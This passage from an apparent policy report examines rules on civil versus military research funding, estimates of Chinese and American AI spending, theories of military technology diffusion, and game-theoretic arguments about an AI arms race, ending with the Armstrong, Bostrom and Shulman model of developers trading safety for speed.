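The statement is not a law, and universities and their researchers decide whether to apply for the ministry's money. Tatsujiro Suzuki, who wrote the account of Japan in the paper by Altmann and colleagues, judged in 2025 that scientists had kept to the spirit of the pledges. But he reported that the government, worried about Japan's security, was encouraging scientists to do research that could have military uses.

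### One drone project under each rule

Suppose a team at the Technical University of Berlin wants to write software that steers a small drone by camera alone. Rescue workers could send the drone into a collapsed building, where satellite signals do not reach. An army would want it because an enemy can jam those signals.

The team first applies to Horizon Europe for a rescue drone. It confirms that the work is exclusively civil, the reviewers agree, and the project gets its grant. A military research laboratory could join to help map earthquake ruins. The university's civil clause permits the project, and the Japanese council would not object to a similar one in Japan.

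An army then asks for a version that keeps flying under jamming and follows enemy vehicles. Horizon Europe would reject an application for this work. The European Defence Fund could pay for it if organisations from several countries applied together, but the civil clause would bar the Berlin university from taking part. A Fraunhofer institute or a Bavarian university could take its place. A Japanese team could apply to the defence ministry's fund, against the advice of the Science Council.

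Two of the team's graduates start a company to sell the drone to fire brigades and armies. The university's clause does not bind them. Before December 2025, they could not have told the Accelerator about the military customers and still met the civilian rule. Now they can, as long as the project also advances civilian use.

If the governments' version of the next programme becomes law, the Berlin team could apply in 2028 for a dual-use grant and name both purposes from the start. The civil clause would then be the only barrier. Loosening the EU rule therefore makes the universities' own rules more important, and may increase the pressure to drop them.

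Once the team publishes its method, engineers in any army can read the paper and build their own version, and none of these rules applies to them.

### What the rules can control

The rules govern the purpose a team declares when it applies for funding, not how the results are used later, and the EU even promotes open access to the papers it funds. It also wants to fund the conversion of civilian technology for military use. In October 2026 the Parliament approved AGILE, a €115 million programme for small defence firms that will support such projects, though governments still had to give final approval, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026).

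Outsiders can learn less from publications at the stage of experimental development. Much of the value of a working drone lies in test data, unpublished code and the skills of the people who built it. An army that did not take part would have to repeat much of that work. A civilian-only rule can therefore delay military use at the later stages, but does little to prevent it at the earliest ones.

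This also weakens Zaharieva's case for dropping the rule altogether. If the line between civil and defence research is artificial because the technology is general, the rule blocks little general research, and removing it would add little. Most of the gain would come from later projects that need both civilian and military customers, and the December 2025 exceptions already cover some of those.

Defenders of civil clauses can reply that a clause keeps a university's laboratories, doctoral students and professors off weapons projects, even if it can't keep an army from reading their papers. SIPRI's description of military research as a separate world fits this claim, although defence ministries may also prefer a few closed institutes for secrecy. Altmann and colleagues worry that universities short of civilian money will drop their clauses to get defence funding, which would make the clauses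 weak protection when they are most needed.

Defenders of these rules also care about how other countries see the research. Altmann and colleagues argue that purely civilian work builds trust between nations and gives universities a general standard for choosing foreign partners. Universities that lose this trust can lose partners, as Chinese universities did when their links to the defence sector led American universities to end partnerships with them.

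Civilian status did not protect scientific cooperation when war came. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has been barred from military work by its founding convention since 1954. It admitted scientists from both sides throughout the Cold War, but after Russia invaded Ukraine it decided not to renew its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes. The German laboratory DESY went further and banned joint publications. A rival government also has little reason to trust that one laboratory is civilian if it knows that the same country funds military research at another.

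The defenders have firmer evidence that dual-use money restricts who can take part. Under the December 2025 law, the Commission may limit dual-use projects in the Accelerator to companies from the EU and selected partner countries, and may exclude companies under foreign control. Civilian projects keep the old, more open rules. If the next programme mixes the two kinds of research, officials will have to decide which projects need such limits, and scientists who never intended military use may no longer be able to choose their partners freely.

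## How much was spent, and whether spending brings military advantage

People in Washington who want more money for military AI often start from China's spending. No government publishes a full account of its AI spending, so comparisons between countries rest on estimates. The best-known figure for China did not measure research.

### The $70 billion claim

On 26 July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, then the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, estimated that "total spending for artificial intelligence systems in China" had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That would require growth of about 80% a year. The Air Force did not publish a method for the estimate.

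The estimate covered all spending on AI systems, regardless of who paid or what the systems were for, so a bank's purchase of a customer-service program could count. Market researchers count in a similar way. I-Connect007's *Worldwide Spending on Cognitive and Artificial Intelligence Systems to Hit $12.5B* (2017) includes servers, storage and business services in its world forecast for 2017. By that definition, China alone would have made up nearly the entire world market, so Jamieson either used a much broader definition or overestimated.

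Jamieson also described China's goal of an AI industry "boasting [$]150 billion in cash" by 2030. This is probably the State Council's target of 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion, for the size of the core AI industry.

Others then treated the forecast as a government budget. Within days TNW (2018), a technology news site, repeated it beside a figure of "a couple billion" for the United States. A year later two writers in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, compared the $70 billion, a forecast of all AI purchases in China, with the $4 billion that a single US government department, the Pentagon, planned to spend on AI research and development. MIT Technology Review reported that by the end of 2019 the number was circulating among policymakers as a projection of Chinese government spending.

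CNAS (2019), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly put Chinese government spending on AI "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars." As evidence, it noted that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan (about $14.7 billion). But such commitments mostly went into investment funds that would spend their money over many years, if they raised it. Shanghai's AI fund started work in August 2019 with a tenth of its target.

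### Building an estimate for 2018

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019), of Georgetown's CSET, estimated how much China's government spent on AI research. They started from the finance ministry's accounts, which put central and local government spending on science and technology at 832.7 billion yuan in 2018, or $120.7 billion at the exchange rate they used. The accounts separate basic research from later work but do not identify AI spending. For each category, Acharya and Arnold therefore chose one large programme that published project descriptions, estimated how much of it was AI, and applied that share to the whole category.

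The study based its estimate for basic research on the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of such work. A keyword search of the foundation's 2018 grants found 1,268 that mentioned AI or its methods, worth $118 million, or 3.1% of the money. In the foundation's own figures for its main grant programme, AI alone received 1.2%, and AI and automation together received 3.2%. The study estimated AI's share at 1% to 3%.

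For applied research and experimental development, they used the National Key R&D Programmes, which fund work on practical problems. They read 40 calls for proposals, with 594 sub-projects. Of these, 22 counted as AI under a strict test, which required a clear mention of AI or intelligent systems, and 85 under a generous test, which also accepted words such as "smart" and "robot". They assumed equal shares within each programme because the calls gave no budget for each sub-project. On that assumption, AI received 3% of the money under the strict test and 13% under the generous one. They lowered the upper figure to 10% because much of the additional money was for robots, factories and infrastructure, where hardware could account for most of the cost.

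Estimating defence research required more guesswork because China does not publish its defence research budget. The accounts left 308.8 billion yuan of science spending unexplained. Earlier scholars had attributed such gaps in the central government's accounts to the defence agencies and estimated that about 60% of the money went to research and development. Acharya and Arnold applied the same method to local governments, which produced an estimate of at most 185 billion yuan for defence research. They assumed that the armed forces devoted about the same share of their research spending to AI as civilian agencies did, between 1% and 10%.

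| Type of research in 2018 | Public spending, all fields | Assumed AI share | Estimated AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 billion yuan | 1% to 3% | 0.65 to 2 billion yuan ($90 million to $290 million) |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 billion yuan | 3% to 10% | 11 to 37 billion yuan ($1.6 billion to $5.4 billion) |
| Defence research | up to 185 billion yuan | 1% to 10% | 1.8 to 19 billion yuan ($0.3 billion to $2.7 billion) |
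| Total | | | 13.5 to 57.5 billion yuan ($2.0 billion to $8.4 billion) |

The paper presents these figures only as "rough orders of magnitude" and rates the total as very uncertain. It concludes that the Chinese government probably spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, and at most something closer to $10 billion.

They were more confident in ruling out the tens of billions others had suggested. China's finance ministry reported about $63 billion in public research spending across all fields of science in 2018, excluding the unexplained portion. Spending $70 billion a year on AI research would have exceeded that total, and even $20 billion would have taken almost a third of it while China was also investing heavily in many other technologies.

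### The assumption that matters most

The total depends mainly on the AI share of applied research and experimental development. Raising that share from 3% to 10% adds about $3.8 billion, well over half the gap between the lowest and highest totals. Raising the defence share from 1% to 10% adds about $2.4 billion, and the range for basic research adds only $0.2 billion. Each percentage point of applied research and development adds about $540 million, nearly six times as much as a point of basic research.

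That share depends on which project descriptions are counted as AI, which is hard to judge well. A call for a "smart" traffic system may pay mostly for cameras and cables, while a call for better medical scanners may pay for a neural network without mentioning one. The authors also applied the share to all Chinese applied research and development, although the calls they read covered only 13.6 billion yuan of proposed spending and ran mostly into 2019.

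The defence figure has a different weakness, which is that its lower bound applies the smallest AI share to the largest possible military budget and so is not a true minimum. If only half of the unexplained money was military, the lower bound would fall by half. Because the estimate assumes equal shares, it also cannot show how much the PLA favoured AI over ships or missiles. MIT Technology Review concluded from the study that most Chinese AI money seemed to go to non-military research. That may be true, but it largely follows from the method used to calculate the defence figure. The magazine later corrected its article to treat the military estimate more cautiously.

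The total leaves out government guidance funds, which Western commentators often include and which produce the largest numbers. Acharya and Arnold found 48 funds that might invest in AI, with targets totaling $628 billion. Chinese funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, which would give these 48 at most $209 billion. If they invested a fifth of that in a year, a fast pace for such funds, they spent about $40 billion on all technologies. If 5% to 20% of that went to AI, they spent $2 billion to $8 billion on it. Acharya and Arnold thought the real figure was probably lower. Companies could also spend the money on offices or marketing, so only a fraction of it would go to research.

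### A second team's check

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, tested whether a fair comparison of US and Chinese government spending on AI research was possible. Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, looked only at civilian spending. They accepted a Chinese sum as comparable if it came from the central government, went mainly to AI, funded research and was likely to be paid. They also used the definition of AI that US agencies use in their official count of AI spending, which puts robots, networks and large databases in separate categories.

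The result was $138 million for 2018, made up of $32 million from the National Natural Science Foundation, $24 million from the National Key R&D Programmes and $82 million from the AI megaproject in the 2017 plan. The government had published the megaproject's winners but not the amounts they received, so the team assigned a share of its announced budget to AI. That $82 million probably covers several years of work.

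The two teams agreed closely on basic research, with Colvin and colleagues also finding an AI share of about 1%. They differed on the key programmes. Colvin's team found 61 projects with AI-related keywords, read the descriptions and kept 11. Many of the projects they excluded used the words "artificial intelligence" but had little to do with it. The 11 projects received 0.7% of the money, whereas Acharya and Arnold estimated AI's share at 3% to 13%. If 0.7% applied to all Chinese applied research and development, the low estimate for civilian AI research would fall from $1.7 billion to about $0.5 billion.

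Colvin and colleagues advised against any such extrapolation, including their own, and concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the total. The foundation and the key programmes account for only about a tenth of China's public civilian research money, and they are among its most open parts. Both teams had also picked programmes known to fund AI, which could bias an estimate for the rest.

The $138 million is a lower bound on a narrow category because it leaves out AI work inside robotics projects, most local government spending, and the regular funding of universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Like the $70 billion, it is unsuitable as a headline figure. A yuan can also buy more research than its exchange rate suggests. For example, Chinese foundation grants may not pay a professor's salary, while grants from the American National Science Foundation can cover two months of it.

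Acharya and Arnold's range is still the more useful guide to total spending. Its assumptions are weak but explicit, and they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the total to reach tens of billions.

### American plans for 2020

The US government planned to spend $973.5 million on civilian AI research in fiscal 2020, which began in October 2019. This included $654.4 million for projects mainly about AI and $319.1 million for AI work within other computing projects. Acharya and Arnold cite a Bloomberg Government analysis that put the DoD's planned AI research and development at $4 billion, up from about $1.4 billion the year before. Planned civilian and DoD spending together came to about $5 billion, near the middle of the range for China in 2018.

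The comparison suggests that neither government was dramatically outspending the other on AI research. It doesn't show which spent more, because the American figures are plans for one year, the Chinese figures are estimates for an earlier year, and the two use different definitions of AI. The DoD's figure nearly tripled in twelve months, which may partly reflect a wider count of work already under way.

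The United States planned to spend about four-fifths of its public AI research money on defence. On Acharya and Arnold's figures, China's share would be between 15% and a third, but that range depends largely on their assumption about the PLA. The $4 billion the United States planned for defence is also more than their upper bound of $2.7 billion for Chinese defence research. This gives some reason to doubt that China was far ahead in military AI spending, but it is not strong evidence that the United States was ahead.

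### What the United States spends in 2026

American contract records now give a more detailed picture, though they cover purchases as well as research. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Brookings Institution), Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched federal contracts for descriptions that mention "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Their latest batch of 1,743 contracts covers September 2023 to March 2026.

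The potential value of these awards is $91.8 billion, up from $4.6 billion in the previous batch. The DoD holds $90.7 billion of it, or 98.9%. The health department comes next with $138 million, and NASA has $45 million. The government had obligated, or legally committed to pay, only $7.2 billion, about 8% of the potential value.

Potential value is the most the government could spend under a contract if it used every option and placed every possible order. Most of the $91.8 billion is in contracts where the government sets the price of each order separately. An agency that signs one with a ceiling of $10 billion may order $50 million of software, decide it does not work and stop. Officials find high ceilings convenient because they can buy more later without a new competition, so the ceilings do not indicate how much the DoD will spend.

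The $7.2 billion covers a batch of contracts spanning 30 months, so it amounts to at most $2.9 billion a year. Searching contract descriptions for "AI" misses software described in other terms and includes ordinary data services that a vendor or official has labelled as AI. It also mixes research with office tools. The total therefore can't be compared directly with the $4 billion of research planned for 2020, although the growth since 2023 is too large for labelling alone to explain.

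Budget requests are even further from actual spending. In April 2026 the DoD asked for $58.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI and for connecting its command systems, according to MeriTalk. Of this, $46 billion was for a multi-year programme to build government-owned computing infrastructure. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the department had been buying separate clusters of graphics processors as needs arose, which it considered wasteful. The department also asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million more for the projects in its January 2026 strategy.

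The $46 billion was part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted Congress to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary defence bill. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, is now looking for "different vehicles" after acknowledging that the reconciliation bill is probably dead, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The $46 billion is a request, so counting it as American military AI spending would repeat the mistake that others made with Chinese investment funds.

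Civilian research funding shows the same gap between what the administration requests and what Congress provides. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $3.9 billion for the National Science Foundation, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. For 2027 the administration again asked for about $4 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 but that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science, Scientific American reported. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that private capital cannot replace public money for basic research and that the cuts would weaken national security despite record defence spending.

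The official count of civilian AI research also covers more than it did for 2020. NITRD, the government programme that coordinates computing research, still counts both projects mainly about AI and AI work within other projects. In its report for fiscal 2022, it began to include the new National AI Research Institutes, so part of any increase since 2020 comes from that addition.

### Public money beside company money

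Companies spend far more on AI than any of these public programmes. At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors that it expected capital spending of about $200 billion that year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta planned $115 billion to $135 billion. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but AI data centres were the main reason for the increases. Even at the low end, the three plans total about $490 billion, more than 150 times the annual rate at which the US government has been committing money to AI contracts. Denford and colleagues cite a forecast that worldwide AI spending of every kind will rise from $1.75 trillion in 2025 to $2.52 trillion in 2026.

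Capital spending by companies is not research, so the ratio compares different things, but it does show who pays for the computers that run the leading models. A defence ministry, like other customers, can use those models for much less than they cost to create, so a state's own AI budget is a poor measure of the technology its armed forces can get. Comparing public research budgets also leaves out the advantage the United States gets from having these companies within its jurisdiction, and the advantage China gets from its own large AI companies.

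### Does defence research help private research?

A well-known argument for military spending on science is that, during the Cold War, it produced technology that later enriched the whole economy. The economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tested a version of this argument in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), examining whether government research funding, particularly for defence, leads companies to spend more of their own money on research or replaces it.

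The economists used two sets of data. One covers 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, over 23 years. The other follows more than 12,000 French companies from 1980 to 2015. A simple comparison of industries would mislead, because governments may put money into industries already doing well. The economists therefore used changes in each country's total defence research budget, and each industry's usual share of it, to predict how much defence money the industry would get. Wars and threats largely determine the total budget. The American defence research budget rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, for reasons unrelated to the commercial prospects of chemicals or electronics.

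When government research funding in an industry rose by 10%, companies in that industry then increased their own research spending by about 4.3%. A later version of the paper puts the effect at 5% to 6%. These are percentages of different totals, so the gain in dollars depends on how much private research an industry already does. Companies also employed more research staff, which suggests the money paid for more work and not only higher salaries. Productivity grew faster in industries where defence money had raised private research.

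This is good evidence that defence research can strengthen civilian industry. However, a threat that raises research budgets also raises weapons orders, and a company may do more research because it expects those orders. The effect is an average over many industries, and most of the data is older than deep learning and doesn't treat AI as a separate industry.

The influence runs from military to civilian work, which is known as spin-off. This does not show that civilian research grants create the military power that governments hope for when they link their AI strategies to defence. The strengthened industry might later supply better equipment to the armed forces, but Moretti and colleagues did not measure that effect.

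They also found that government research money in one country raised private research in the same industry in other countries. This is an added benefit for an alliance but a drawback for a state seeking an advantage over its rivals. However, the data covers OECD members, which are mostly friendly to one another, so it doesn't show how much China gains.

### Horowitz: money matters less than adoption

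In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz examined why some armed forces turn new technology into power while others do not. He argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial intensity and the organisational capital it demands. Financial intensity means how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational capital needed depends on how far an armed force must change its training, careers and habits to use the innovation. An armed force must meet both demands to adopt it.

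Aircraft carriers are the leading example of how developing a military technology first doesn't guarantee an advantage. Britain built the first ship with a full-length flight deck in 1918. But the Royal Navy mostly saw aircraft as support for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies learned to mass carriers and use their aircraft as the main striking force. By the early 1940s, those two navies had the advantage. Carriers required a great deal of money and organizational change, and very few states have ever mastered them.

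Horowitz's other cases show the effects of cost and reorganisation separately. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required less reorganisation, so wealth and scientific capacity largely decided which states could build them. Suicide bombing was cheap but difficult for established groups to accept. Older organisations with settled ways of fighting, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it, while many younger groups did.

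He applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), which compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, a general technology with many uses rather than a weapon. If companies develop the important systems for commercial customers, many states can buy or copy them, and being first brings only a short advantage. Success then depends mostly on organisation. If the important systems have no civilian equivalent, which may be true of battle-management software, they will spread more slowly and the leader will keep its advantage for longer.

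The problems that auditors found at the DoD and that Chinese experts described in the PLA fit this argument fairly well. Many involve skills, data and testing, and a larger research budget would not solve them directly.

The theory is hard to use for prediction, because explaining a victory by the winner's flexibility is circular if winning is the only sign of flexibility. Horowitz tried to avoid this by using signs that can be observed in advance: how much an organisation spends on experiments, how old it is, and how narrowly it defines its main task. These signs conflict for the DoD, which spends more on experiments than any other armed force but is also old and strongly attached to ships, aircraft and tanks.

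War can also quickly change an armed force's capacity. After Russia's 2022 invasion, Ukrainian units adapted cheap commercial drones within months, with help from volunteers and small companies. Horowitz could answer that these units were willing to experiment, as his theory requires, but few analysts could have measured that willingness in 2021.

### Ding: spread through the economy matters more than being first

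Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, looks at the whole economy rather than just the armed forces. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, which improve steadily and find uses in almost every industry. Ding argues that the state that spreads such a technology most widely gains more than one that dominates the newest and fastest-growing industries, even if other states lead in invention. The common view is that dominating those industries is how states rise. The gains from spreading a technology take decades and depend on training many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local needs.

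Ding tests the two views on three industrial revolutions. He argues that Britain's rise owed more to the spread of iron machinery through many trades, and to the mechanics who could build and repair it, than to its dominance in cotton. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals and had many of the best scientists, but the United States overtook Britain economically because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries and trained many more mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Ding attributes its failure to do so partly to the faster spread of computers through the American economy, helped by a larger supply of software engineers.

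Ding and Allan Dafoe link this to war in *Engines of Power* (2023). They find that electricity changed armed forces slowly, through many separate uses, in countries whose civilian industry could support them. If AI follows the same path, a single programme or breakthrough will matter less than the number of engineers and firms that work with it every day. Ding has also argued that China does much better on measures of invention than on measures of how widely it uses new technology. On that view, the usual comparisons of research spending overestimate China's strength.

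By this argument, civilian funding for graduate training in Canada and South Korea would matter more in the long run than a megaproject aimed at world-leading results. A government could strengthen its armed forces by spreading skills through its economy, even without mentioning them in its strategy. The benefit would come slowly and be hard to attribute to any one budget.

Ding's main subject is economic growth, however, and a state can win an important military contest without the strongest economy. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States but matched it in nuclear weapons and missiles by concentrating its resources. Concentration could work again if a few military uses of AI, such as finding submarines or breaking into computer networks, turn out to matter far more than the rest. Ding also uses only three historical cases, and the United States had other advantages over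 Germany and Japan, including a larger population and more natural resources.

AI may also take effect faster than machine tools did. If AI systems take over much of the research that improves AI, the leader's advantage could grow before the technology spreads, and being first would matter more than Ding expects. His defenders can reply that electricity also improved quickly in the laboratory, decades before most factories reorganised around it. An armed force would still have to connect a better model to its sensors and weapons and train people to use it.

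Horowitz and Ding agree that a lead in research spending is a weak predictor of military advantage, but they would spend additional money differently. Horowitz's work supports spending on training, data and experiments inside the armed forces, while Ding's supports spending on engineers across the economy. Both arguments depend on many states being able to obtain the technology, which was a safer assumption in 2018 than it is now because the most capable models need computing centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. In Horowitz's terms, the financial intensity of building a leading model has risen sharply, so fewer states can build one. The cost of using one has not risen in the same way. Most armed forces therefore depend on a supplier, often a foreign one, or on models that anyone can download.

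## The argument that states are in a military AI race

Many politicians describe AI as a race that one country will win, though Horowitz and Ding give reasons to doubt that a lead in research spending brings lasting military advantage. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes examples from both American parties. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause to work on safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer said that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind everywhere. If Vance and Schumer are right, one country's civilian research strategy gives another country a reason to spend more on its armed forces.

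### The argument step by step

People who see a military race rely on four claims, though they seldom set them all out:

1. A rival's civilian AI money is also military money, because the technology is dual-use.
2. That money buys military advantage.
3. The advantage goes to whichever state is first.
4. Each state must therefore match its rivals' pace, even if it has to accept more risk.

The conclusion depends on all of the first three claims. For example, a rival's civilian research poses no military threat if it is used only in hospitals and banks, and a state can wait and copy its rival if being second is nearly as good as being first.

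The Canadian and Japanese AI strategies of 2017 offer no support for the claim that states are in a military AI race. China's plan of the same year tells civilian and defence institutions to share their results, so foreign readers have some reason to count its civilian programmes as military. American politicians have done so. In a televised debate in 2019, the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said the United States was potentially "losing the AI arms race to China". According to Foreign Policy (2019), he based this on China's access to data and its investment in AI research rather than its weapons.

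The DoD made the claim about advantage in its 2018 strategy, warning that failing to adopt AI would leave it with old systems "irrelevant to the defense of our people", as Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) reports. Inside Privacy's *Defense Department Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* quotes a similar passage, which says the United States and its allies must adopt AI to "prevail on future battlefields". Both passages are about adopting AI, not about adopting it first. A state that adopted AI two years after its rival would still meet the requirement, unless a war came in between.

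The State Council's AI plan opens with the aim "to build China's first-mover advantage in the development of AI", in DigiChina's translation. That sentence is about AI in general and about making China a leading power in science and technology, so it supports the idea of a technology race more than a military one.

None of these passages includes the claim that a state must accept more risk, and in 2018 the DoD promised research on safer systems. Pete Hegseth made that claim in a Department of War memo in January 2026. He expected the contest over military AI to remain a race for a long time, concluded that "speed wins", and preferred the risks of imperfect systems to the risks of moving too slowly. He also described the United States as already ahead. A state can therefore use the race argument whether it leads or trails, either to keep its lead or to close the gap.

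### The security dilemma

A state may feel it must match a rival's investment even if neither wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis described this problem, the security dilemma, in 1978: the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Suppose one state pays for AI that helps its air defences react faster. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the software will only be used for defence, so it buys something similar. The first state takes that purchase as proof that it was right to worry and buys more, so both have spent money without becoming safer.

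*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that "security dilemma" describes military AI better than "arms race". In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. The paper also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who objected that making a rival less secure is not obviously bad, since a frightened rival may be less likely to attack. Glaser argued that the harm comes from how the rival responds, and that arming is sometimes rational even for a state that expects a response.

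Dual-use funding makes the dilemma worse because outsiders cannot see the military share. Satellites can photograph a rival's ships and missile silos, but a grant for object-recognition software looks the same whether the software is used in a hospital scanner or a drone. Even Acharya and Arnold could only estimate within a wide range how much of China's defence research went to AI. An official who will be blamed for underestimating an enemy has a strong reason to pick the top of such a range, or to count the civilian money as well.

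Governments add to the uncertainty when they deliberately join the civilian and military sectors. China's policy of military-civil fusion gives American planners a reason to treat any Chinese laboratory as a supplier to the PLA. Chinese planners have equally good reason to treat American companies the same way, because Hegseth wrote in the Department of War memo that commercial innovation fuels the race and that the department would use hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment. On that basis, an official in Beijing could count Amazon's data centres as part of the American military effort.

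In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note that the prisoner's dilemma is especially severe when states cannot tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. All sides then escalate for fear of being exploited. The same reasoning applies when states cannot tell civilian research from military research. A promise that a programme is civilian is easy to make and hard to check, so a rival has little reason to rely on it.

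### A game with two states

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows when this fear leads to a race. In this game, two states each choose either to race or to hold back, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell gives state A's payoff first and state B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
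| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which two RAND mathematicians devised in 1950. A would race whatever it believed about B, even if it were certain that B would hold back.

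Now suppose that the payoff for racing alone is only 2.5, perhaps because the winner ends up with unreliable weapons or a frightened neighbour that looks for other ways to hurt it. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back, since the payoff for mutual restraint is 3, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. Game theorists call this a coordination game, or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both states hold back and one in which both race.

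Which outcome A should aim for depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. Call that probability *p*:

- Holding back pays 3 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2*p* on average.
- Racing pays 2.5 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, or 2 + 0.5*p* on average.

Holding back and racing have equal expected payoffs for A when 1.5*p* = 1, so A should hold back if it thinks the chance of B holding back is at least two-thirds. This threshold rises with the payoff from racing alone, from 53% when that payoff is 2.1 to 91% when it is 2.9.

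In this game, a bad estimate can cause a race that neither state wanted. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 2.6 on average and racing 2.4, so A holds back. Then a report greatly overstates B's military spending, and A lowers its estimate to 60%. Holding back is now worth 2.2 and racing 2.3, so A races. B had not changed its plans before this, but now it races too, and A's generals will probably conclude that the report was right.

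American officials have overestimated a rival before. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, cites the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when exaggerated estimates of Soviet forces shaped American policy and later proved false. The claim that China's government would spend $70 billion on AI is a similar exaggeration. Estimates can also be too low. A state that wrongly trusts its rival ends up holding back alone, which is its worst result in both versions of the game.

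The numbers in the table are invented, and only their order matters for the first result. The useful question to argue over is whether racing alone is better than joint restraint, because more accurate estimates of China's budget might stop the race only if racing alone is worse.

### Racing to the Precipice

States do not only choose whether to race. They also choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the standard model of that choice at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has these variables:

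- *n*, the number of teams.
- *c*, a team's capability, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
- µ, the weight of capability. When µ is large, skill mostly decides who wins, and when it is small, cutting corners does.
- *s*, the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e*, the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

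Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, because the AI works with probability *s* and a working AI of its own is worth *e* more than a rival's. So the gain is ε*se*/µ. The loss is an extra chance ε of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, which gives

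*s* = µ / (*en*),

with a maximum of 1. Safety is the weight of capability divided by the number of teams times their enmity.

When µ and enmity (*e*) are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%, while five teams choose 0.2 and the chance is 80%. For full safety at this enmity, µ has to reach 2 with two teams and 5 with five. If enmity falls to 0.5 while µ stays at 1, two teams choose full safety and five teams choose a level of 0.4.

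Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
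| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every case compared, the danger is greater when teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead.

This seems to contradict the security dilemma, where ignorance of the rival is the problem, but the two results concern different kinds of ignorance. In this model, every team is certainly racing, and the uncertainty is about how good each one is. In the two-state game, a state doesn't know whether its rival is racing at all. A state would ideally learn that its rival was holding back without learning how close the rival was in capability, but the same spies and satellites tend to reveal both.

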